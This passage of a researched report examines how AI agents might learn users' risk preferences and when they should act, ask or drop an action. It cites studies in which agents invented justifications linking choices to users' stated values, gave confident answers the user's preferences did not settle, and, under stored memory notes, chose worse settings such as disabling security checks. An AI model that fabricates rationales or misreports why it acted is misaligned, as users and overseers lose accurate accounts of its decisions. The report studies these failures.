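Different methods also give different results for the same person. In Garagnani's first experiment, the average r was 0.3 from the price list and 6.3 from the investment task, and people's two scores were almost uncorrelated. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave six tasks to 1,507 people and found that the tasks did not place them consistently on an absolute scale of risk preference.

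Garagnani's main test is close to what a proxy agent would have to do. He fitted an r to each participant and used it to predict their choices between 32 other pairs of lotteries. Predictions from the price list were correct for 67% of choices in one experiment and 69% in the other. Assuming that everyone was risk-neutral, which requires no measurement, predicted 65% correctly in both, so measuring each person improved accuracy by two to four percentage points.

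### Imaginary money

In most laboratory tasks, participants know that the experimenter may pay out on one of their choices. An agent's set-up questions would probably have no money at stake. To test how much this matters, Holt and Laury multiplied every prize by 20, so that Option B paid $77 or $2, and ran one version with imaginary money and another with cash.

| Stakes | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
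|---|---|---|---|
| Original prizes, paid | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 times higher, imaginary | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| 20 times higher, paid | 81% | 13% | 6% |

Of the 93 people who completed both of the higher-stakes lists, 44 were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, 7 were less cautious and 42 did not change. The gap widened as the prizes grew. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 90, the 18 participants made an average of 5.3 safe choices with imaginary money and 7.2 with real money. Six of them took B only in the last row, where it paid $346.50 for certain and carried no chance of the $9 prize.

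Some of the increase in risk aversion with higher stakes may be due to the order of the lists, since the low-stakes list always came first. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury accepted this point from Glenn Harrison and colleagues, who had found that the order magnified the effect of stakes. Order is less likely to explain the difference between real and imaginary money at the same stakes, because both of those lists came after the low-stakes one.

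If the difference holds outside the laboratory, an agent fitted to users' answers to hypothetical questions will tend to take too much risk, especially when a lot of money is involved. The traveller might accept a 45-minute connection in a hypothetical question, then regret that answer when a real $560 depended on it.

### Asking people about themselves

A much simpler method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual risk attitudes*, analysed a survey in which 22,019 people in Germany rated their willingness from 0 ("not at all willing") to 10 ("very willing"). The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0.

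Economists distrust such questions because people lose nothing by answering carelessly or flattering themselves. Dohmen and colleagues therefore visited a separate sample of 450 people at home and asked the same question. Later in the visit, these people made a series of choices between an even chance of €300 or nothing and a certain payment, which ranged from €0 to €190. Each participant had a one-in-seven chance of being paid for one of their choices. People who had described themselves as more willing to take risks required a larger certain payment to give up the gamble.

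The survey also asked about five areas of life: driving, money, sport and leisure, health, and career. Answers for any two areas typically had a correlation of about 0.5, so a person's answer in one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. One underlying component accounted for about 60% of the variation across all six questions, but this mostly repeats the same finding, since six answers that all correlate at 0.5 would give 58%. People seem to have a general attitude to risk, but a developer who knows only that attitude will often be wrong about a particular area.

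Dohmen and colleagues then compared the answers with what people did. The general question predicted all four behaviours they examined: owning shares, playing sport, being self-employed and smoking. But the question about the relevant area was usually the better predictor. For example, people one standard deviation more willing to take career risks were 43% more likely to be self-employed. The imaginary €100,000 investment predicted share ownership but neither smoking nor self-employment.

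These are differences between groups of people. Few Germans are self-employed, so an agent that guessed "self-employed" would usually be wrong, even about people who welcome career risks.

### Why self-reports are steadier than tasks

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared self-reports with behavioural tasks. They gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a day of tests with 39 measures of risk-taking, and 109 of them took the tests again six months later. The average correlation between first and second scores was 0.68 for self-reported attitudes, 0.65 for reports of how often people did risky things, and 0.46 for tasks. For a general factor that captured what the measures had in common, the correlation was 0.85, but this factor explained almost none of the variation in task scores. When Frey and colleagues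 averaged each person's rank across the tasks, the result was close to what random ranking would have produced.

The tasks look worse in a later meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combined 358 measures from 579,114 people. Its estimates of reliability, here the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error, were 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for tasks. Different kinds of measures barely agreed, with average correlations of about 0.1 or less.

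Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer general questions about risk by recalling how they have behaved, so each answer sums up many real episodes. A task records only a few choices in an unfamiliar game. Its wording and layout may affect those choices more than the person's character does, and the prizes may be too small to make anyone think hard.

One defence of the tasks is that measurement error makes them seem to agree less than they do. Garagnani cites work by Ben Gillen and colleagues, who found that common measures of risk attitude correlate more strongly after a correction for this error. Measurement error probably explains part of the weak agreement, but Frey and colleagues made a similar correction and the gap between tasks and self-reports remained. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures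 agreed.

A consistent but mistaken self-image is unlikely to be the only reason a person's self-reports agree with one another. Frey and colleagues cite indirect evidence from research on impulsivity, where other people's descriptions of a person correlate at about 0.5 with the person's own description and at only about 0.1 with the person's results on tasks.

The best argument for tasks, at least for AI agents, is that they fix the odds, whereas a self-report mixes a person's attitude to risk with their beliefs about how dangerous things are. Suppose the traveller calls herself cautious about connections partly because she thinks people miss half of them, when the true figure is one in ten. An agent that combined her answer with the correct odds would still treat her as very cautious, although she might take the cheap ticket if she knew the odds. A developer could reduce this problem by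 stating the odds in the question, but the question would then be a kind of lottery task.

### Records and averages

Observing a user's choices directly avoids the problems of faulty memory and hypothetical stakes. For example, an investment agent with access to a user's trading history can see real decisions of the kind it will make. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider such records highly valid where they exist.

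But the records rarely show what the user turned down. If the traveller bought a ticket with a three-hour connection, she may have wanted the margin of safety, or she may never have scrolled down to the faster flight. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that behaviour also depends on opportunity, since someone without a car will have a clean driving record whatever their attitude to risk. In their data, reports of how often people did risky things had a reliability of 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for unethical behaviour. Records are therefore likely to be most useful for regular habits. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest following an observed trade with a question, such as how satisfied the user was with it.

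For a new user with no history, the agent can start from population data, perhaps adjusted for age or sex. Apart from whether it is fair to treat people according to their group, the adjustment would not help much. In the German survey, sex, age and height together explained about 12% of the variation in answers to the general question. Adding parents' education, income, wealth, religion and many other characteristics raised this to only 17%. With age and height held constant, women's answers were about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than men's. If answers follow a bell curve, an agent that guessed a woman was more cautious than a man of the same age and height would be right about 57% of the time.

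A developer would also have to get the direction of each adjustment right. Clatterbuck and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the German study, associate both height and well-educated parents with greater caution. Dohmen and colleagues found the reverse, since taller people and those whose parents had more education were more willing to take risks.

### Matching the data to a learning method

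Different kinds of data suit different ways of training or instructing an agent, and records of behaviour suit imitation learning. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, the agent learns to do what the user did in similar situations, so it books long connections for a traveller who has always booked them. In a more ambitious form, inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to infer what the user was aiming for and apply that to choices she has never faced. This requires an assumption about how her goals and her attitude to risk produced her past choices.

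Self-reports suit prompting, in which the user's description of herself becomes part of the agent's instructions. Prompting takes little effort and is easy to correct, but it works badly if she does not know her own attitude to risk or cannot put it into words. Language models also tend to apply instructions too widely, so a model told that she is careful with money might start buying insurance on everything.

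Choices between gambles suit preference modelling. The user compares or rates options, the developer trains a model to predict the ratings, and the agent looks for actions with high predicted ratings. Developers already use this method to train language models on people's feedback. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a well-known agent of this type in simple grid worlds and warn that the comparisons it learns from may contain no information about risk. For example, if the agent shows the traveller two completed trips, she will prefer the cheap one that arrived on time, whether or not she would have gambled on it beforehand. To learn her attitude to risk, the agent has to show her the options and their odds before anyone knows the result.

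Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards prompting and imitation because they think self-reports and real behaviour are better evidence than hypothetical gambles. They advise against using hypothetical gambles to fit agents. If developers do so anyway, they recommend using questions from the area where the agent will work, broad answer categories, and choices that resemble real ones.

### Why a close fit can predict worse

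The argument for broad categories is that measurements of risk attitude are noisy. *How serious is the measurement-error problem in risk-aversion tasks?* analyses repeated answers in 16 datasets covering four tasks, and finds that about half of the variance in people's scores is measurement error.

Suppose a score is the user's true attitude plus a random error that averages zero. If error makes up half of the variance in scores, the errors vary as much as the true attitudes do. An agent that takes every score at face value will then be as inaccurate, on average, as one that ignores the scores and treats everybody as typical. The best policy is to place each user midway between the typical attitude and her own score. The table gives the average squared error of each policy, with the error from treating everybody as typical set to 1. The first and last rows use the estimates by Bagaïni and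 colleagues for self-reports and tasks.

| Reliability of the score | Take score at face value | Treat everyone as typical | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

With a typical task, then, copying the user's score exactly would produce three times as much error as not measuring her at all. Even the best use of the score would remove only a quarter of the error that would remain without measurement.

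Adding detail to the model makes the problem worse. If an agent has one number to fit to ten of the traveller's answers, a slip in one answer moves the number only slightly. If it has ten numbers, it can overfit, which means it reproduces all ten answers, including the slip, and repeats the mistake whenever a similar choice comes up. More answers help, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one. But each extra question takes up time the agent was supposed to save.

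Using broad categories is one way to keep an agent from fitting noise. The compromise in the table is another, and it has the advantage of letting the agent move closer to the individual as evidence builds up. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly suggest using population averages as a default and adjusting from there.

### One question and five classes

A prompt that says "my willingness to take risks is 3 out of 10" leaves the model to decide what a 3 means for a flight connection. In the scheme that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose, the developer decides in advance. The user answers the 0 to 10 question, and her answer puts her in one of five classes, each with its own preset agent. Their example is how early to arrive for an international flight:

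| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The developer also has to grade the agent's possible actions from extremely safe to extremely risky. Experts could do this by hand, or the developer could calculate the grades, for instance by having the most cautious agent judge each action by the worst 5% of its possible results.

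The agent may then learn from the user, but only within one area of life. If a cautious user keeps choosing slightly riskier flights, her agent can book tighter connections without moving her pension into shares. It can ask whether a layover was too long, too short or about right. If her behaviour differs greatly from her answer, it can move her to another risk class.

The scheme uses the steadiest kind of evidence, and most people could complete it in a few seconds. The German results also support keeping what the agent learns within one area, but they give less support to the opening question. Dohmen and colleagues found that a question about the relevant area usually predicts behaviour there better than a general question does, and an agent that only books travel doesn't need a measure of the user's attitude to risk in general.

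Five classes may also be too many to assign from a single answer. The standard deviation of answers in Germany was about 2.4 points. If the question has a reliability of 0.61, the average for self-reports, random error alone would often shift a person's answer by two points between occasions. The classes are only two or three points wide, so many users would get a different agent if they signed up on a different day. Later learning could correct this, but until then a user might arrive at the airport an hour or two earlier than she wanted because of how she felt when she signed up.

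The link between answers and actions is weaker still. The German study shows that people who answer 7 tend to take more risks than people who answer 5, but it doesn't show how early either group wants to reach the airport before a flight. The developer has to choose those figures, such as two hours for the first group and three for the second.

Clatterbuck and colleagues did not test the scheme and called for more research on it. Financial firms have long assessed their clients with hypothetical questionnaires, as IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* notes, so the approach is at least practical. The closest evidence on its accuracy comes from one of Garagnani's tasks, which also sorted people into five categories, based on a single choice among six gambles. It predicted only 61% of their other choices, fewer than the assumption that everyone is risk-neutral did. That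 result depended on the utility function he used, and people chose a gamble rather than reporting their own attitude to risk, so it does not settle whether the scheme's five classes would work.

A direct test would give some users the agent for their class and others the default agent, then compare how often each group rejected its agent's actions. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that some people might be happier with an agent whose attitude to risk differs from their own. If so, a developer who measured every user's attitude perfectly could still assign some of them the wrong agent.

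## How well do AI models predict what a particular person would choose?

A developer could have a language model predict each user's choices from her past bookings, messages or answers to a long questionnaire, instead of sorting users into risk classes. Published results on how accurate such predictions are seem to conflict, largely because researchers have tested different tasks and compared the models with different baselines.

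### Averages, types and individuals

The traveller's agent has to predict one woman's next booking. This is a different task from estimating a population average, as an airline does when it wants to know how many passengers would accept a 45-minute connection in Frankfurt. It also differs from acting out a type of person, as a model does when a market researcher tells it to book "as a thrifty student".

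Suppose again that 30% of passengers would refuse the connection. A model that predicts refusal for a random 30% of passengers gets the average right, but its predictions for individuals are right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Predicting that everyone will accept would be right 70% of the time. More generally, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that shuffling a model's predictions among people assigns them to the wrong people but leaves the average and the spread unchanged.

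A model can predict the average effect of an experiment fairly well without predicting how individuals will answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared people's answers in 12 behavioural experiments with a model's prediction for each person. In an experiment on framing, the wording of the question shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the predicted answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was only 0.003. For the Allais choices, the model predicted the same answer for everybody. In the experiment where the model was best at telling individuals apart, with a correlation of 0.26, its predicted average effect was slightly in the wrong direction.

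A model that can act out a personality type may still mispredict a particular person, since two thrifty students can disagree about whether to book a trip with a tight connection. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models fill in a personality questionnaire on behalf of real people. When the prompt contained a person's actual trait scores, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers. Giving the models the person's social-media posts instead did not consistently improve their predictions. The models also did worse on people with very high or very low scores, often because their answers stayed near the middle. This is a drawback for a proxy agent, because users with unusual attitudes have the most to gain from one.

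### The average person and the same person later

An early result seemed to show that models could predict individuals well. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the interviews to answer survey questions as each person would. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the widely quoted accuracy of 85% is relative: the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. When the model was given only demographic facts instead of the interviews, it scored about 70% on the same measure.

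The retest is a sensible ceiling, because if the changes in a person's answers are random, a model can't be expected to predict them better than her own earlier answers do. If she repeats 80% of her answers, a model that matches 68% of her answers scores 85% (68/80). A score also needs a floor, which is the accuracy someone could achieve without knowing anything about her. The floor can be high if people tend to answer alike. For example, if most people answer 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, a prediction of 4.5 for everyone is rarely far wrong.

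Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents. Six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average person's answer would have done. So Ahn and colleagues made that comparison in four public datasets, using predictions from the original studies' own models. A score of 100 means exact agreement, and the scoring differs between rows:

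| Dataset | Language model | Average of other people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies with earlier survey participants | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| Survey of 2,058 Americans | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies | 71.36 | 73.30 |

The average scored higher than the model every time. In the survey of 2,058 people, participants' own earlier answers scored 81.63. The model reached 89% of that retest score, and the average reached 93%.

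The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because computing the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which an agent in a new situation may not have. Ahn and colleagues therefore also subtracted the average answer to each question from both the predictions and the real answers, and compared what remained. The predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in how people differed from the average. In the first dataset the figure was 4.4%, and it rose only to 5.7% when they subtracted the model's own averages from its predictions instead.

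Simple demographic predictions are another baseline. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the typical answer for a person's demographic group matched 58.9% of individual answers to a long-running US social survey, and none of four language models did better. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the demographic predictions.

### Digital twins

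In this research, a digital twin is a language model that has a detailed record of one person and answers as that person. The broadest test is in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), who built twins of 1,784 people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job.

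Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so an answer that is one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers matched differences between people's answers to the same question.

| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
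| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Two and a half hours of questions per person improved accuracy by 0.002 compared with demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved more but was still low, at 0.197. If answers follow a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would correctly predict which of two people gives the higher answer about 56% of the time.

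Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve while accuracy does not. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts predicts 3 for both. A model with the full record predicts 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order, but both predictions are still off by one point. The right order might be enough for a company ranking its customers. The traveller's agent also needs to know how cautious she is, because it can't tell whether she would take the connection just from knowing that she is more cautious than her neighbour.

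The twins did worse at telling people apart on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Their accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Their answers also showed more knowledge than the people they stood for had. A twin of the traveller might therefore choose as if she knew how often passengers miss a connection in Frankfurt, even if she doesn't.

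### Why a longer record helps so little

Ahn and colleagues offer the best explanation so far. They split an answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + the person's general tendency + her reaction to this question + noise

Ahn and colleagues used data from 2,058 people who had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, to split the variation around the average answer into three parts. Stable reactions to particular questions made up 54.8%, noise made up 38.8%, and a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people made up 6.4%. The language model recovered about a third of the general tendency. It recovered only a tenth of the stable reactions, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

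A long record of someone's personality does little to predict how she will react to a particular question unless the record covers that subject. The model did much better on questions about support for government policies than on other questions. But missing information is only part of the problem. A standard regression that used the same records, plus other participants' answers to the question, explained two to three times as much of the variation as the language model did.

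When researchers trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its predictions became almost as varied as real answers, but they matched the right individuals less well than before.

Newer general-purpose models still often fail to predict a person's exact answers. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash part of a person's record and had them predict the withheld answers. Averaged over 29 areas, mostly questionnaires, the three models got between 39% and 42% exactly right. Chiron, a model that Ye and colleagues trained for this purpose, got 50%. In four areas left out of its prediction training, Chiron got 39%, which was still higher than the other models' scores in those areas. Special training evidently helps, but the study compared Chiron only with other language models, so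 the results do not show whether it predicts better than guessing the most common answer to each question.

These results suggest that an agent can predict a user's choice better from her own closely similar choices, and from other users' choices in the same situation, than from a general description of her. If the traveller has turned down three short connections, those refusals are probably a better guide to whether she would accept a fourth than her answers to 500 questions about herself would be. They won't help much the first time the agent has to choose a pension fund for her.

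### Predicting attitudes to risk

Far fewer studies are about choices between risky options. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 400 personas that another language model had invented. Half the personas are men and half are women, aged 20 to 60. One is a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who follows the stock market.

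In the first task, the models labelled each persona risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse and 24.5% of the men. Liu and colleagues count this as agreement with earlier research, which finds women more cautious on average. The direction is right, but the gap is so large that it looks like a stereotype. If the gap were about a quarter of a standard deviation, as in the German survey, and the same number of people were risk-averse overall, the shares would be roughly 64% of women and 55% of men.

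In the second task, the models divided $10 between a share fund and government bonds. Llama put an average of $6.33 into shares for men and $5.11 for women, and less for personas in their fifties than for younger ones.

The third task was harder. The models chose between a gamble, such as a 30% chance of $200 and otherwise $100, and each of seven certain amounts. Liu and colleagues used the amounts at which the models switched between the two options to estimate prospect theory's parameters, including λ, the weight of losses relative to gains. The differences between men and women almost disappeared. Llama's λ was about 0.5 for both, whereas the median for Tversky and Kahneman's students was 2.25.

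To improve the match, Liu and colleagues took each persona's label from the first task and paired a statement that fitted it with one that did not. For a risk-loving persona, the fitting statement might be about the thrill of a gamble. They then trained the models by direct preference optimization, which minimizes

−log σ(s × [log(π(f) ÷ π₀(f)) − log(π(m) ÷ π₀(m))])

π(f) and π(m) are the probabilities the model gives to the fitting and mismatched statements, π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities before training, s sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the fitting statement more likely relative to the mismatched one.

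They tested the result on new personas of four kinds. The table shows λ before and after training.

| Persona's attitude | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk with gains and losses | 0.42 → 0.16 | 1.03 → 0.98 |
| Seeks risk with gains, avoids it with losses | 0.53 → 0.74 | 1.05 → 1.07 |
| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | 0.31 → 0.13 | 1.03 → 1.01 |
| Avoids risk with both | 0.32 → 0.55 | 1.03 → 1.09 |

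Every change was in the intended direction, but the trained models were still far less cautious than people. After training, Llama's choices for personas like Emma, an accountant described as avoiding risk in any decision, still gave losses less weight than equal gains.

The training was also circular, because its labels came from the models' own guesses in the first task. It may simply have taught the models to apply their stereotypes more consistently. And since the personas were fictional, there were no real choices to check the predictions against. The study shows how models act out a type of investor, but not how well they would predict an actual investor's choices.

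*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had two ChatGPT models predict real participants' risky choices from facts such as age, gender, education and income. The predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. An agent might therefore make different predictions about the same user depending on the language she writes in.

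A model's own tendencies may also affect its predictions. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models differ consistently in their attitudes to risk across tasks such as steering a drone and allocating hospital care. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins' answers were closer to the answers the same model gave without any personal data than to the real people's answers. If the same is true of risk, a cautious user's twin will shift towards the risk attitude of whichever model the developer chose.

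### Acting on preferences the user has stated

An agent's job is easier when the user tells it what she wants, but it still has to apply her preference to the options on the screen. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this on copies of six kinds of website, with 14 tasks that included buying milk, booking a flight and choosing a flat. The agents' instructions contained either one of 12 values or preferences, such as tradition, frugality or vegan food, or none. The four agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, all now old. About 76% of the runs reached the final page, which left 427 to analyse.

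The preferences did change what the agents chose. Agents given the same instruction also took more similar steps than agents given different ones. But discount labels and bestseller badges often overrode the instruction. With such badges, GPT-4o finished tasks that involved a value in 2.6 steps on average, compared with 5.9 without them. The agents then sometimes made up a connection to the user's value, for example by reasoning that organic milk was innovative. A log of an agent's reasons is therefore weak evidence that it followed the user's preference.

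When given no stated preference, the agents in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' test leaned towards cheap and popular options. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found a different default. They had three models make 240 choices between hotel rooms for a user, and calculated how much extra the models would pay for each feature. For example, if a harbour view raised the chance of picking a room as much as a HK$400 discount did, the model would pay HK$400 extra for the view. The models would generally pay more than human guests had in an earlier study. A model may therefore favour low prices when buying milk but not when booking hotels.

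A little information about the user shifted these amounts. Examples of cheap past choices or a description of a student on a tight budget lowered them, and expensive examples or a business trip raised them. This is encouraging for an agent that has only a few of its user's bookings. But the users were imaginary, so the experiment shows that the models adjusted in the right direction, not that their amounts match what real guests would pay. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews other work in which models followed uncommon preferences less reliably and fell back on stereotypes.

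### When the preferences do not settle the answer

Sometimes what the user has said is compatible with more than one choice. Suppose the traveller ranks four extras in this order: direct flight, aisle seat, checked bag, meal. One ticket includes the direct flight and the meal, and another includes the aisle seat and the bag. Her ranking does not show which ticket she would prefer:

| Possible values (flight, seat, bag, meal) | Flight and meal | Seat and bag |
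|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3, 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 10, 9, 8, 1 | 11 | 17 |

Both rows fit her ranking, but they lead to opposite choices. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) calls this epistemic indeterminacy, meaning that the available information does not determine the answer. The paper tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model, OSS-120B, on matched questions with and without an answer. Accuracy was much lower on the questions without an answer, and near zero in several settings.

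For pairs like the two tickets, all four models almost always picked the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had twenty. The models rarely mentioned that this was an assumption, and when Hosseini and colleagues gave credit to answers that did, the gap barely changed.

A confident answer in such a case is made up, because it depends on a rule the user never gave. If the agent had evidence that 60% of people with this ranking choose the direct flight, it could still give that probability as a forecast. But it could not honestly present the choice as following from her instructions.

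Making models more hesitant does not solve the problem by itself. When "not enough information" was a listed option, the models recognized more of the unanswerable questions, but on some tasks Claude also chose it when the answer did follow from the preferences. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made a similar mistake without that option, because they sometimes stopped searching before they found the chain of comparisons that determined the answer.

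Structural indeterminacy is different because even complete preferences can leave no acceptable outcome. For example, two tourists and two guides might all find one another equally suitable. A strict rule might forbid any pairing in which a tourist and a guide who are not matched would be at least as happy with each other as with their current partners. Every pairing would break that rule. Asking the four people for more detail would not help, so someone would have to relax the rule. The models often failed to detect that no solution existed. When the prompt allowed "no solution" as an answer, they detected such cases more often but also declared some solvable cases impossible.

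### Stored traits in unrelated tasks

Many agents keep notes about their users from one session to the next. These notes could help with prediction, but they can also influence tasks to which they are irrelevant. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 105 scenarios in which an agent had notes about a user's private life and then did a professional task. In one, the notes describe a user who skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The agent must choose "quick" or "comprehensive" data checks, and skimming novels is no reason to choose "quick".

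Stored notes about traits such as haste, thrift and comfort with risk changed the agents' behaviour in these unrelated tasks. Across eight models, such notes pushed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes of the same length.

These rates do not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Some notes also shared words with the settings, which made the mistake easier. When they swapped in notes without the shared words, the effect fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4. They also scanned 6,062 real tools that agents can use and flagged 10% as vulnerable. They tested 50 of the flagged tools and produced the effect in 42.

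The result matters for any agent that stores its user's attitude to risk. In the scenarios, a user's relaxed attitude in private life could lead an agent to turn off security checks at work. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise keeping what an agent learns within one area of life, which would address this. But current memory systems often drop the context when they save a note, so an agent may later treat a remark about reading novels as a general preference for speed. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant notes fully solved the problem. The models rarely asked the user a question before acting, even when they were free to.

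## Is it enough to predict what the user would refuse, and when should the agent ask?

Language models are poor at predicting exactly what a person will choose. But the weak version of the proposal needs only a yes-or-no prediction for each action, which the agent can check by asking the user.

If the traveller would accept several tickets, the agent needs a second rule to pick one, such as the lowest price or the best average result. That rule implies an attitude to risk, which will be the developer's unless someone fits the rule to the user. So in practice, an agent that only predicts what the user would refuse is likely to rule out tickets using the user's attitude to risk, but choose among the rest using the developer's.

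Whether she would refuse also depends on which other options she knows about. She might accept a $560 ticket until she hears of a $400 one with the same three-hour connection. A developer therefore has to decide which options the agent should assume she knows about when it predicts her answer. If she knows every fare, she may refuse everything except her favourite, which would make the weak version equivalent to the strong one.

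Finally, an agent can correctly predict that a user will accept a plan and still miss an objection she has later. The traveller may accept a 45-minute connection on Monday but object on Thursday, when she learns that the last train from Lisbon leaves soon after she lands.

### Act, ask or drop

The agent can do three things with a possible action: take it, ask the user first, or drop it. Let q be the probability that she would refuse if asked, b the benefit if the action is welcome, h the harm if it is not, and c the cost of asking, including her time and the delay. If dropping the action counts as 0 and she answers correctly, the average values are:

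- act: (1 − q)b − qh
- ask: (1 − q)b − c
- drop: 0

Asking always costs c but prevents the harm. It beats acting when qh > c, or q > c/h. It beats dropping when (1 − q)b > c, or q < 1 − c/b. Here are the results for two purchases, each with a benefit of 10 and a cost of asking of 1:

| | Non-refundable (h = 200) | Refundable (h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the chance of refusal is | below 0.5% | below 20% |
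| Ask if it is | 0.5% to 90% | 20% to 90% |
| Drop if it is | above 90% | above 90% |

If the traveller is asleep and the fare expires at midnight, the agent can only act or drop the purchase. Acting is better when q < b/(b + h), which is 4.8% for the non-refundable ticket and 67% for the refundable one. For very small matters, asking may never be worthwhile. If a choice of seat has a benefit of 1.5 and a harm of 1.5, and a question puts a burden of 1 on the user, asking is not worthwhile at any q.

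The rule compares averages, so using it means adopting a particular attitude to risk. For someone like Kate, who squares probabilities, the range for asking about the non-refundable ticket would run from about 0.25% to 68%. So even an agent that only predicts refusals needs to know something about how its user feels about gambles.

Deciding whether to ask for approval is one case of a general idea in decision theory, the value of information. A question is worth the improvement the agent expects the answer to make to its decision, minus the burden of asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate this value for several possible questions and ask the best one, as long as its value was positive. In one of their four tasks, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to pick which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across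 tasks and levels of burden, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. These included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. A fixed confidence threshold is a poor fit for the two tickets above, because the right thresholds for them differ by a factor of 40.

A well-chosen question can also settle more than one action. If the traveller's answer about tight connections applies equally to her next 20 refundable bookings, and she would not object during those bookings unless asked, the threshold for asking falls from 20% to 1%.

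Developers' written rules support a similar approach but don't give thresholds. Under Claude's Constitution, the model should not take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. This is close to the weak version, although the principals include Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude as well as the user. The constitution also advises special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's rules, as noted earlier, also allow the model to ask. Under both sets of rules, the model must judge how likely a refusal is and how much harm an unwelcome action would do.

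### What a bad forecast costs

Suppose the agent puts the chance of refusal for the non-refundable ticket at 0.3%, when it is really 3%. At 0.3%, acting looks slightly better than asking, so it buys the ticket. At the true 3%, the values are:

- act: 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 200 = 3.7
- ask: 0.97 × 10 − 1 = 8.7

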